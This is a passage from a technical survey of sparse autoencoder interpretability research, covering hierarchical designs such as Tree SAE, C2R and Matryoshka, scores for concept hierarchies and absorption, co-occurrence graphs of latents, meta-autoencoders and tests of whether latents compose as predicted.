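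### Explicit parents in Tree SAE

A Matryoshka autoencoder has general and specific latents but no record of which belongs to which. *Tree SAE* builds the links into the encoder. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one a parent from an earlier layer, or an artificial root if it has none. A latent with a parent can fire only if that parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}(i)}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

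The loss adds up reconstructions layer by layer, much as in the Matryoshka design. If a "labrador" latent is a child of a "dog" latent, it can fire only when "dog" also fires, so hard absorption between the two is impossible.

However, the rule only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so that activation can be arbitrarily weak. A "labrador" latent attached to the root is free of this constraint and can still absorb "dog". Each latent also has only one parent, so "labrador" cannot be a child of both "dog" and "begins with L".

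To screen out unrelated pairs, *Tree SAE* uses the reconstruction condition mentioned in the previous section, which is a test of direction. The score for a parent $p$ and child $c$ is

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

where $d_c^*$ is the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child fires. A high score means that both decoder directions help to build the child's concept. The probe is necessary because the child's own encoder tends to be nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder, even for a correct pair.

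The training procedure assigns child latents to parents according to each parent's capacity, which is the total loss on the inputs where that parent fires. It places the children one at a time, each with the parent that has the most capacity per child, counting the new one. For example, if two parents had capacities of 90 and 40, the first would get four of five children and the second would get one. The procedure repeats this calculation at intervals and moves only dead latents. The initial assignment is meant to put each child where it will receive useful gradients and doesn't depend on meaning, so any relation in meaning between parent and child has to develop as they train together.

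Tree SAE's developers trained it on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents and compared it with TopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders. A matching-pursuit autoencoder picks latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. To count hierarchical pairs, they sampled 100 parents per dictionary and required the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than the others, whether the candidates came from its own links or from a search for latents that fire together. This is partly expected because its training rewards the alignment that the test measures.

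Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK. The matching-pursuit design reconstructed them best but did worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting. Children of the same Tree SAE parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they were not simply duplicates.

The main drawback is dead latents, since a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. In one four-layer run without reassignment, 8 per cent of the latents in one layer were dead. Reassignment brought the figure close to zero, but the developers still report more dead latents than in other designs. Some links in the finished tree also fail the direction test.

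### Penalising overlap across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep the dictionary flat and add a penalty that applies to a whole batch of tokens. The usual sparsity penalty looks at one token at a time and so can't register that a general latent fires on some tokens and is missing on others. For each latent $i$, C2R finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

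$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative, and $\lVert z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch. In a batch of 100 tokens with the familiar parent and child, the quantities are:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
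| Total activation (L1) | 11 | 10.41 |
| Sum of the two norms | 3.16 + 1 = 4.16 | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 |
| Cosine between decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| C2R penalty for each latent | 0 | 2.21 |

L1 favours absorption, but the sum of norms favours separate latents. When the parent latent also fires on the tenth token, its norm rises only from 3 to 3.16, while the specialised latent's norm falls from 1.41 to 1 because it no longer has to include the parent's direction.

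Jin and colleagues present this as a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, provided that the degree of absorption, $\delta$ in the previous section, exceeds a threshold. In the example the threshold is 0.25, where the norms add up to 4.12. This is less than the total for separate latents, so the norms alone would leave a quarter of the absorption in place. At the median ratio Jin and colleagues measured in real pairs, the threshold is about 0.10. The factor $\rho^2$ closes this gap by making the whole penalty zero when the directions are perpendicular. It also protects unrelated latents. Without $\rho^2$, a score for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

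The results below are averages over five random seeds, for dictionaries with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. OrtSAE, an earlier design, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The dead-latent figures come from a separate comparison on the same model.

| | Absorption rate | Mean cosine with nearest latent | Prediction score | Dead latents |
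|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

In Jin and colleagues' figures, Matryoshka had much less absorption than C2R, although they describe C2R as the best on absorption in this comparison. Matryoshka also had less absorption on Llama-3-8B. C2R was lower only on Qwen3-8B, where every design scored below 0.01. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE on Gemma is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Its low cosine is expected because the penalty acts directly on that quantity. C2R does preserve the model's predictions slightly better than Matryoshka, and it can be added to other designs. Adding it to a TopK autoencoder cut absorption from 0.268 to 0.075.

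C2R adds little training time, because its computation runs only on every fifth step and searches for neighbours within random blocks of 8,192 latents. Its effect on interpretation is a more serious problem. If the network itself stores two related features in overlapping directions, C2R still pushes their latents apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. An analyst who looks for families of latents by comparing decoder directions will find fewer in a C2R dictionary, regardless of which features the network contains.

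### Dividing latents by expert, domain or duration

Other designs divide the dictionary in ways that only partly separate general latents from specialised ones. Scale SAE consists of several smaller autoencoders, called experts, and more than one can be active on an input. An expert may specialise while some of its latents remain general, so researchers still have to measure how general each latent is.

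SAE Boost combines a general dictionary with a second one trained to reconstruct the general dictionary's errors on a chosen domain. This adds specialised latents without retraining the general dictionary. But the errors also include common features that the general dictionary missed or absorbed. For example, a latent in a second dictionary trained on medical text might respond to any list of numbers, because such lists are common there. Measuring how often the latent fires on other text would reveal this.

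Persistent SAE gives its latents learned timescales, which separates features that last for many tokens from brief ones. This also differs from separating general latents from specialised ones. A highly specialised latent for one court case could stay active for a thousand tokens, while a latent for commas fires briefly but in text on every subject.

### Scoring a hierarchy

Each of these designs came with its own evaluation, which makes claims about hierarchy hard to compare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a common set of requirements and a score for each. The tests used images, but the activation scores apply to text without change.

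A basic requirement is that each latent stands for one understandable thing. As a proxy, they take the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on them. A latent for labradors fires on images that resemble each other and scores higher than one for animals. Two further scores concern the links between latents:

- **Abstractness** is the share of links in which the child scores as more specific than its parent by this proxy.
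- **Sibling similarity** compares children of the same parent. It averages the image representations of each child's 20 strongest examples and takes the mean cosine between those averages.

As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the scores to the human-made class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The abstractness score was 0.94, close to the ideal of 1.

The remaining four scores concern how parent and child fire. In an invented example with 10,000 images, "labrador" is the only child of "dog". "Dog" is active on 400 images, "labrador" on 100, and both on 92. On 37 of those 92, "dog" fires at least as strongly as "labrador".

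| Score | What it measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is | 92/100 = 0.92 |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong, when both are active | 37/92 = 0.40 |
| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child is active when the parent is | 92/400 = 0.23 |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, over images with an active child | −0.9 |

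To keep the arithmetic short, the correlation is calculated from only five of the images. The "labrador" latent has activations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on them, and the "dog" latent has 5, 6, 4, 3 and 1. The "dog" latent tends to get weaker as the evidence for a labrador gets stronger, although both latents are active on all five images. Activation implication cannot detect this, because it measures only whether a latent is active.

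Some of these scores can fall below 1 without indicating a problem. A refinement frequency of 0.23 is reasonable if most dogs in the collection belong to other breeds that have no latent. Low dominance can be legitimate too. In one learned hierarchy, "egg" was a child of "chicken", but an image can clearly show an egg without showing what animal laid it. Dominance also depends on how strongly the network stores each feature, so a low score does not prove absorption.

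### Hard and soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues call the negative pattern soft absorption. In the parent and child example from the previous section, if absorption is half complete ($\delta = 0.5$), the parent latent's activation is the parent's strength minus half the child's. With the parent fixed at strength 1, the latent fires at 0.75 when the child's strength is 0.5, at 0.5 when it is 1 and at 0.25 when it is 1.5. The hard form begins only when the child's strength reaches 2 and the latent stops firing.

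To see how common this is, Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder, each with about 6,144 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. Two of the six are Matryoshka designs. One is the design of Bussmann and colleagues. The other has no fixed order of latents, but must reconstruct the input from the 64 strongest latents, from the 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A parent latent can therefore stay active alongside its child in the reconstructions that allow more latents.

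Only one of the six, H-SAE, has explicit links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues drew a link where the parent was active in at least about 90 per cent of the child's activity, weighted by the child's strength. They removed latents with too few firings and parents with implausibly many children. Matching pursuit left no links at all on CLIP. The table gives four of the remaining designs, averaged over three seeds:

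| Design, on CLIP | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents on the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The plain TopK autoencoder scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. Its activation scores were weaker, with low dominance, low correlation and few children active alongside their parents. Both Matryoshka designs had better activation scores overall, but the linked latents in the nested-dictionary version were mostly abstract, and its children were barely more specific than their parents. This result is much less favourable than the one from the first-letter task. The data and settings may explain part of the difference, since the smallest nested dictionary here had only 96 latents.

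Nested sparsity produced the deepest hierarchy and more frequent refinement. One branch divided birds into several kinds and chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs, but it also included angels under birds. The depth is partly illusory, however, because about 1,700 latents overlapped heavily with their closest sibling (Jaccard similarity above 0.5) and may be redundant. These near-duplicates were mostly on the lower levels, where the difference in abstractness between parent and child also shrank.

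Matryoshka training therefore reduces hard absorption but does not prevent soft absorption. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design, but in each, many parent latents weakened as their children grew stronger. The trends were similar for all three image models, which suggests that autoencoder training is the main cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study did not measure the parent feature in the raw activations. CLIP itself may represent "dog" more weakly in a close-up that is clearly a labrador. Comparing the parent latent with a linear probe on the same images would distinguish these explanations.

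### An imposed order is not a discovered one

H-SAE shows most clearly that an architecture can make latents fire together without making the children more specific than their parents. It gives each of its 361 parents exactly 16 children and activates one of them when the parent is selected. Its co-activation scores were therefore high, and on their own would have suggested an orderly hierarchy. But its abstractness score was close to zero, meaning that children were nearly always less specific than their parents. In one example, the parent responded to living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the top images for one child had nothing visible in common.

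The same caution applies to designs with better scores. Even if trained on random vectors, a Matryoshka autoencoder would still have early and late latents, and a Tree SAE would still have parents and children. A latent's place in the structure can therefore suggest a hypothesis about the network but can't confirm it. The TopK result is better evidence, because TopK training imposes no hierarchy and the linked latents still differed in abstractness as expected. Even that difference could come from the images rather than the network, since every picture of a labrador is also a picture of a dog.

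### Which design for which purpose

Matryoshka is the best-supported choice when an analyst needs general latents that fire reliably, for example to detect or remove a broad concept in text. It had the lowest absorption in most of the comparisons and did best on two tests of removing or disturbing one concept without affecting others. The analyst should choose group sizes that put the parent of interest and its children in different groups, and should check the early latents for hedging.

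C2R added to BatchTopK suits work where faithful reconstruction matters most, because it loses almost no reconstruction quality and still removes about two-thirds of the absorption. It also suits an analyst who wants to sort latents by density and breadth after training, without a built-in ranking, but not one who wants to study how decoder directions overlap.

Tree SAE is useful for browsing because it supplies links that analysts have to infer with other designs. Each link still needs the direction test and a look at the examples. For images, the nested-sparsity Matryoshka design offers more levels, provided that the analyst first merges near-duplicate siblings. Analysts who already have a good general dictionary and are interested in one domain can train a second dictionary on the first one's errors instead of starting again.

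A flat autoencoder and probes on the raw activations are a better starting point for finding out whether the network itself organises concepts from general to specific. A hierarchical autoencoder can then serve as a comparison. A parent-child pair that also appears in the flat dictionary deserves more confidence than one that appears only in the hierarchical dictionary, where the architecture requires such pairs.

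## Finding groups of latents and the parts of a single latent

A flat dictionary has no links between its latents, so an analyst has to look for structure after training. Grouping latents that fire together can reveal larger units, and breaking up a single latent's decoder direction can reveal smaller ones.

### Weighing joint firings against chance

In a co-occurrence graph, each node is a latent and each edge joins two latents that often fire together. For each pair of latents, the analyst counts the tokens on which both fire, turns the counts into edge weights and deletes the weak edges. This usually leaves many isolated latents and some connected groups.

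Raw co-occurrence counts make poor weights because frequent latents often fire together by chance. If a latent with density 0.2 and one with density 0.1 fire independently, both are active on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of tokens, or 20,000 in a million. Two related latents that each have density 0.001 and share half their firings coincide on only 500 tokens in a million.

Several measures correct for this. The simplest divides the joint rate $p_{ij}$ by the rate expected by chance, $p_i p_j$. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two latents' on-off records:

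$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Jaccard similarity, which earlier compared the latents active in different domains, can also compare the tokens on which two latents fire. Conditional occurrence is the larger of the two rates at which one latent fires given the other. Three invented pairs show how much the choice matters:

| | Unrelated, frequent | Related, rare | Parent and child |
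|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.1 and 0.001 |
| Joint firings per million tokens | 20,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ratio to chance | 1 | 500 | 10 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Jaccard | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Conditional occurrence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Jaccard ranks the parent and child below the unrelated pair, although the child never fires without its parent. Conditional occurrence gives the parent and child the top score but, like the activation coverage described earlier, it can also be high by chance when one latent is dense. *ISBC* (2026), a study of binary codes for text, notes that PMI and phi always have the same sign. Either can therefore separate pairs that fire together more often than chance from pairs that do so less often. None of these measures corrects for small samples, so two latents that each fire once, on the same token, get the highest possible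 score on all of them.

The unit of text used to measure co-occurrence also matters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for latents that occur in the same documents and uses a normalised form of PMI, partly because too many pairs score highly on conditional occurrence. Some of the pairs it finds share documents mainly because they fire on the same or neighbouring tokens. An analyst interested in links between topics would want to exclude these pairs.

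Even with a good measure, the number of groups is partly the analyst's choice. In one graph in *ISBC*, the standard grouping had three communities, but changing a resolution setting produced between two and four.

Latents that fire together also tend to have related decoder directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its decoder direction alone, with random directions as a control. The match between groups and directions was best when the groups were defined by the phi coefficient. This relationship could come from the text as easily as from the network.

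### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and ambiguity*, built co-occurrence graphs of latents for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They weighted edges by Jaccard similarity, partly to discount pairs in which one latent fires wherever the other does. They then raised the cut-off for edges until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents were isolated, but a small fraction formed groups that fired together more often than chance would predict.

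Larger dictionaries had fewer and smaller groups. The method may account for some of this, because 200 latents are about a quarter of a dictionary of 768 but only 0.4 per cent of one of 49,152. However, pairs that exceeded the chance rate were also less common in larger dictionaries, and that comparison doesn't depend on the cut-off.

Some groups seem to work by composition, where the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its members. One group at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the token "of" in phrases about quantity. It includes a latent for "some of", another for "all of" and a hub latent that is active in every case. On "most of", the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together. As the balance shifts from the "some of" latent to the "all of" latent, the text shifts from "many of" to "almost all of". In a sparser autoencoder for the same layer, with an L0 of 22 instead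 of about 80, a similar group had more distinct categories and less mixing. The amount of composition therefore depends at least partly on the autoencoder.

A group at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small gives a better reason to read latents together. It has one latent for each day of the week and a hub latent that fires alongside any of the seven when the token lacks the space that normally precedes a word. The hub's top examples make it look like a second latent for Tuesday, and Clarke and colleagues noticed its broader role only when they plotted the activations of the whole group. The hub also links the day latents, which fire on different tokens and so are unlikely to be linked directly.

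In other groups, joint firing seems to reflect ambiguity. Five latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small respond to "how", including one for questions ("how did you guys meet") and one for degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Both fire on some phrases, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model represents two possible readings at once. Their example is "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "how" can't depend on the words that follow. A fair test would hide those words and check whether the preceding text leaves the use of "how" ambiguous.

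Co-occurrence alone can't distinguish composition from ambiguity. In composition, both latents' descriptions apply to the token, which is "Tuesday" and also has no space. In ambiguity, usually only one description applies, and an earlier phrase that settles the meaning should stop the other latent from firing. A third possibility is that overlapping latents cover a continuous feature, which could also explain the gradual shift from "some of" to "all of".

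The graph also misses some relations. At layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a group for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". A latent for "one" exists, and its direction is the closest of any latent's to a linear probe for number words, but it rarely fires with the others. Clarke and colleagues suspect absorption, which stops related latents from firing together. Similarly, a group for the months in GPT-2 Small lacks the latent for May.

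The examples are also selected. For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues searched groups of five to seven latents for interpretable cases, and found the groups generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2 Small. The examples show that meaningful groups exist, but not how common they are.

### Graphs of a textbook and graphs of tokens

A graph can also be limited to one subject. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* first removed latents for punctuation, formatting and other generic patterns. It compared each latent's activity in a biology textbook with its activity in history and geology textbooks. An automated judge then checked whether each latent's proposed concept was visible in example sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

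They linked latents that fired in the same sentences, again weighting the links by Jaccard similarity. In this graph, 87 per cent of the edge weight was between latents that were most active in the same chapter. When they instead linked latents that fired in the same chapters, the figure fell to 23 per cent.

The 87 per cent is less impressive than it looks because two rare latents that fire in the same few sentences will usually share a main chapter, whatever they mean. The filter also favours latents concentrated in particular parts of the book. Repeating the whole procedure with sentences assigned to chapters at random would show how much of the result remains.

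An edge doesn't show why two latents fire together. For example, one edge joined "yellow" and "national parks", and most of the sentences where both fired were about Yellowstone. The developers therefore label each edge by comparing sentences where both latents fire with sentences where only one does. A second graph uses a transcoder to link latents at layer 20 to latents at layer 21, but the developers don't claim that it shows the model's unique causal structure.

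In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) built a separate graph for each latent to find latents with similar patterns of context, even if the tokens themselves differ. They took 2,048 latents from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and collected the 30 most common tokens around each one's strong activations. They linked tokens that appeared together at least three times, then sorted the latents into ten groups by comparing the shapes of their graphs.

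They measured success by purity, the share of latents whose type of token (symbols, letters, digits or mixed) matches the most common type in their group. The graphs scored 0.760, groups based on decoder directions 0.754, and simple token counts 0.854. The 0.754 is probably the share of latents labelled as symbols, because the decoder-based method found no group dominated by letters. If so, putting all the latents in one group would also score 0.754, and the graphs matched about 12 more of the 2,048 latents than that. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts because the graphs isolated one group dominated by letters. But that group had a purity of only 0.516, and token counts also did better on letters.

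### Why sparsity rewards composed latents

The groups above consist of several latents that may form one unit. Conversely, a single latent can combine several features. Training for sparsity encourages this, as with the "blue square" latent described earlier, because one active "red triangle" latent can replace two active latents for "red" and "triangle".

The saving requires more latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 composed ones, one for each combination, so composed latents should be more common in large dictionaries.

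*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with known features. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes". A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. When Anders and colleagues trained autoencoders on the compressed values, nearly all the latents pointed along the diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape. Changing the learning rate and the strength of the L1 penalty did not reliably prevent this.

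A penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help either. The four diagonals are the four true features rotated by 45 degrees, so a measure based on the angles within each set gives the same value for both.

The composed latents often persisted even when three-quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The L1 penalty alone doesn't explain this. Suppose that feature strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that reconstruction is perfect. If all inputs are pairs, the average total activation is 1.00 with the true features and 0.94 with the diagonals. If only a quarter are pairs, it is 0.63 with the true features and 0.77 with the diagonals. The true features then have the lower penalty, so the runs that missed them probably got stuck during training.

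This toy case is also unusually favourable to composition, because there are exactly as many combinations as features. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features when each set is large and any one combination is rare. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) supports the general point that frequent co-occurrence makes recovery harder. In its experiments on artificial data, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached a threshold predicted by theory.

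### Meta-autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so researchers look for signs of composition in the dictionary itself. Leask and colleagues treated each latent's decoder direction as a data point and trained a second, smaller autoencoder on these directions. This meta-autoencoder rebuilds each direction from a few directions of its own, the meta-latents:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j$$

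Here $m_j$ is the direction of a meta-latent, $a_{ij}$ is its strength in latent $i$, and $b$ is a bias. The original dictionary had 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. Because it has far fewer meta-latents than there are directions, it can't store each direction separately and has to learn components that many latents share.

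Leask and colleagues' best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, whose meta-latents relate to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R. To interpret a meta-latent, they had a language model describe what the latents that use it have in common.

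A language model then received the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the other four options were random latents, so a vague clue such as "sport" would often be enough. Choosing between latents for Einstein and four other physicists would be a harder test of whether the meta-latents identify the latent.

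The meta-autoencoder explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could include both noise and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-born scientists, so it would be wrong to replace the "Einstein" latent with a list of its parts.

A comparison with smaller dictionaries gives better evidence that the parts are meaningful. Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained directly on the model's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a small dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-autoencoder's performance fell only slightly. The shared components therefore don't arise only from training on decoder directions, although both autoencoders are trained to produce sparse codes and may have the same biases.

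### Stitching small and large dictionaries

Stitching moves latents from a large dictionary into a small one. If a transferred latent reduces the reconstruction error, it contains information that the small dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary probably already represented the same information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the small dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

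Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, a latent with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error. The best threshold for Gemma 2 2B was about 0.4, so the threshold has to be checked for each model.

In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of these latents fires on "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had therefore failed to capture some information, and had not only merged finer distinctions.

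Reconstruction latents included ordinary cases of splitting, but some latents in the larger dictionary were similar to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square". Swapping in the larger dictionary's versions usually lowered the number of active latents, which fits the sparsity argument.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. Small dictionaries leave out some features, and large ones contain latents that break down into parts. Adding latents to small dictionaries lowers the error, which is direct evidence that they are incomplete, but the claim that the latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic depends on how one interprets the decompositions. They studied only two small models and no dictionary larger than 98,304 latents.

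A general concept can change form with dictionary size, which makes it harder to sort latents into shared and specialised ones. "Scientist" may be a latent in a small dictionary but only a common component of many specialised latents in a large one, where a count of shared latents would miss it. It is worth comparing several dictionary sizes or running a meta-autoencoder before concluding that a general feature is absent.

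### What shared geometry can and can't show

The decomposition of "Einstein" shows only that its direction overlaps with directions that other latents also use. It does not establish that the network represents Einstein by combining "scientist" with "German", because a network that learned Einstein as a single unit might still place it near other scientists whose names appear in similar texts.

A perfect decomposition can be misleading. If the directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the one for Tuesday is about 0.80 times the sum of those for Monday and Wednesday. A meta-autoencoder with parts for Monday and Wednesday could therefore rebuild Tuesday without error, but this wouldn't show that the network identifies Tuesday by detecting the days on either side of it.

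One response is to discourage shared geometry during training. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a meta-autoencoder alongside the main one and penalised decoder directions that the meta-autoencoder could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average size of phi between latents by 7.5 per cent and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. An auto-interpretation score (from −1 to 1) rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 per cent of matched latents improved.

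Results for individual latents are also mixed. An ordinary latent for "too" scored 0.727, while the new dictionary's separate latents for "too hot" and "me too" scored 0.681 and 0.174. Separating the two senses may be useful, but the new latents were harder to describe than the one they replaced. They are also more specialised than the original latent, while the parts of "Einstein" are more general than "Einstein" itself, so "atomic" can mean quite different things depending on the method.

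With the strongest penalty, the average size of phi rose instead of falling. Levinson suggests the penalty pushed apart directions whose overlap reflected real structure in the data. So shared geometry is not always a fault to remove, even though it doesn't show how the network computes.

To test whether the network uses the parts, an analyst has to intervene on them. If the network uses the "scientist" component of the "Einstein" latent, removing it from the activation at Einstein's name should weaken predictions about physics more than predictions about Germany. Removing the "German" component should do the reverse. Removing random components of the same size should have neither effect.

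## Testing whether latents combine as their separate meanings predict

If one latent stands for "yellow" and another for "shovel", we might expect both to fire on "yellow shovel". We might also expect removing both to change the model's output by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The first prediction is about signatures, the sets of latents active on an input, and an analyst can test it by encoding text. The second is about effects, so testing it requires intervening on the model. A meta-autoencoder can't test either because it works only with decoder directions.

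The decoder adds directions together, but neither prediction follows from this, because the encoder's activation function determines which latents fire and the layers that later process the activation are nonlinear.

### Signatures in a toy model

Bolik and colleagues first tested signatures on artificial activations with known features. In the smallest version, the activations had 50 dimensions and contained 10, 50 or 100 features with nearly perpendicular directions, each present independently on a fifth of inputs. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, then presented the features singly and in pairs. If features $i$ and $j$ activate the sets $S_i$ and $S_j$ on their own, the pair should activate the union $U = S_i \cup S_j$. Two scores compare this with the actual signature $S_{ij}$:

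$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{ij} \cap U|}{|S_{ij}|}$$

Low recall means some expected latents did not activate, and low precision means some unexpected ones did. Both scores were typically between 0.8 and 1. The clearest failures occurred with ten features and a small dictionary, where recall fell but precision stayed close to 1. Bolik and colleagues suspect hedging, since a latent that mixes several features may fall below its threshold when two features occur together.

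In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, small dictionaries failed the test. Scores rose sharply once a dictionary had about as many latents as there were features, or somewhat earlier in the largest case. A third version used feature directions from a real Gemma autoencoder, and dictionaries of about 200 latents scored worst. Dictionaries smaller than that could score well, but perhaps only because many different inputs activated the same few latents. It therefore helps to check that single features have different signatures before running a union test.

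The toy model shows that an autoencoder can pass this test, but its features occur independently, so training creates little pressure toward absorption or composed latents. In real text, many features imply each other or often occur together.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

For real text, Bolik and colleagues built 200 chains of prompts. Each began with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", and added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". They compared the signatures at the noun's tokens only. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the bare noun should stay active. The lost-latent rate after $k$ adjectives is the fraction that do not:

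$$R_k = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

Here $F(t_0)$ is the signature of the bare noun and $F(t_k)$ is its signature after $k$ adjectives. If 80 latents fire on the bare noun and 48 of them still fire after one adjective, 32 have stopped firing, so the rate is 32/80, or 40 per cent.

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent in Gemma 3, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and increasing the number of adjectives from one to five added roughly 20 percentage points. After one adjective, the rate tended to rise with depth and levelled off at around 50 per cent in the deeper layers.

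These losses are too large for a signature to be a simple list of an object's properties. But they don't show that half of the noun's meaning has disappeared, because adding "yellow" changes more than the colour. The noun now comes one token later and follows an adjective instead of "a", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should stop firing. A useful baseline would be the loss after a change that adds no property, such as "This here is a shovel".

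To find out how the latents dropped out, Bolik and colleagues looked at the pre-activation, the encoder's value before the activation function. They called it near zero if it was no further from zero than the latent's threshold, or than 0.1 in designs without learned thresholds, and negative if it was below that range. They first classified lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80 per cent of these were near zero at the noun and only a few were negative, so most had weak support rather than strong evidence against them. In Mistral, almost all were negative.

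With a threshold of 0.5, the near-zero category includes both a latent at 0.49, which barely missed firing, and a latent at 0, which had no support. In GPT-2 Small, neither category accounted for many of the lost latents. The rest probably had pre-activations above 0.1 but didn't fire because that model's autoencoders use TopK, which excludes even a latent with a clearly positive value if enough others are higher.

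Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's autoencoder to the activations of earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had fired at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The researchers suggest that the model may still use this information even though it no longer shows at the later layer. The evidence is indirect because each autoencoder was trained only on its own layer.

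They also considered two causes of the losses:

- **Interference.** They added random mixtures of latent directions to the activation, scaled to the activation's own length. With positive weights, this produced comparable losses at some layers of the Gemma models. It did not reproduce the rise with depth, and the other models responded differently.
- **Absorption.** The Gemma autoencoders use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, but they lost latents at similar rates to the other designs. Bolik and colleagues conclude that absorption is not the main cause. The comparison is between different models, however, and Matryoshka training does not remove all absorption, so it could still explain part of the loss.

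### The limit on active latents in TopK

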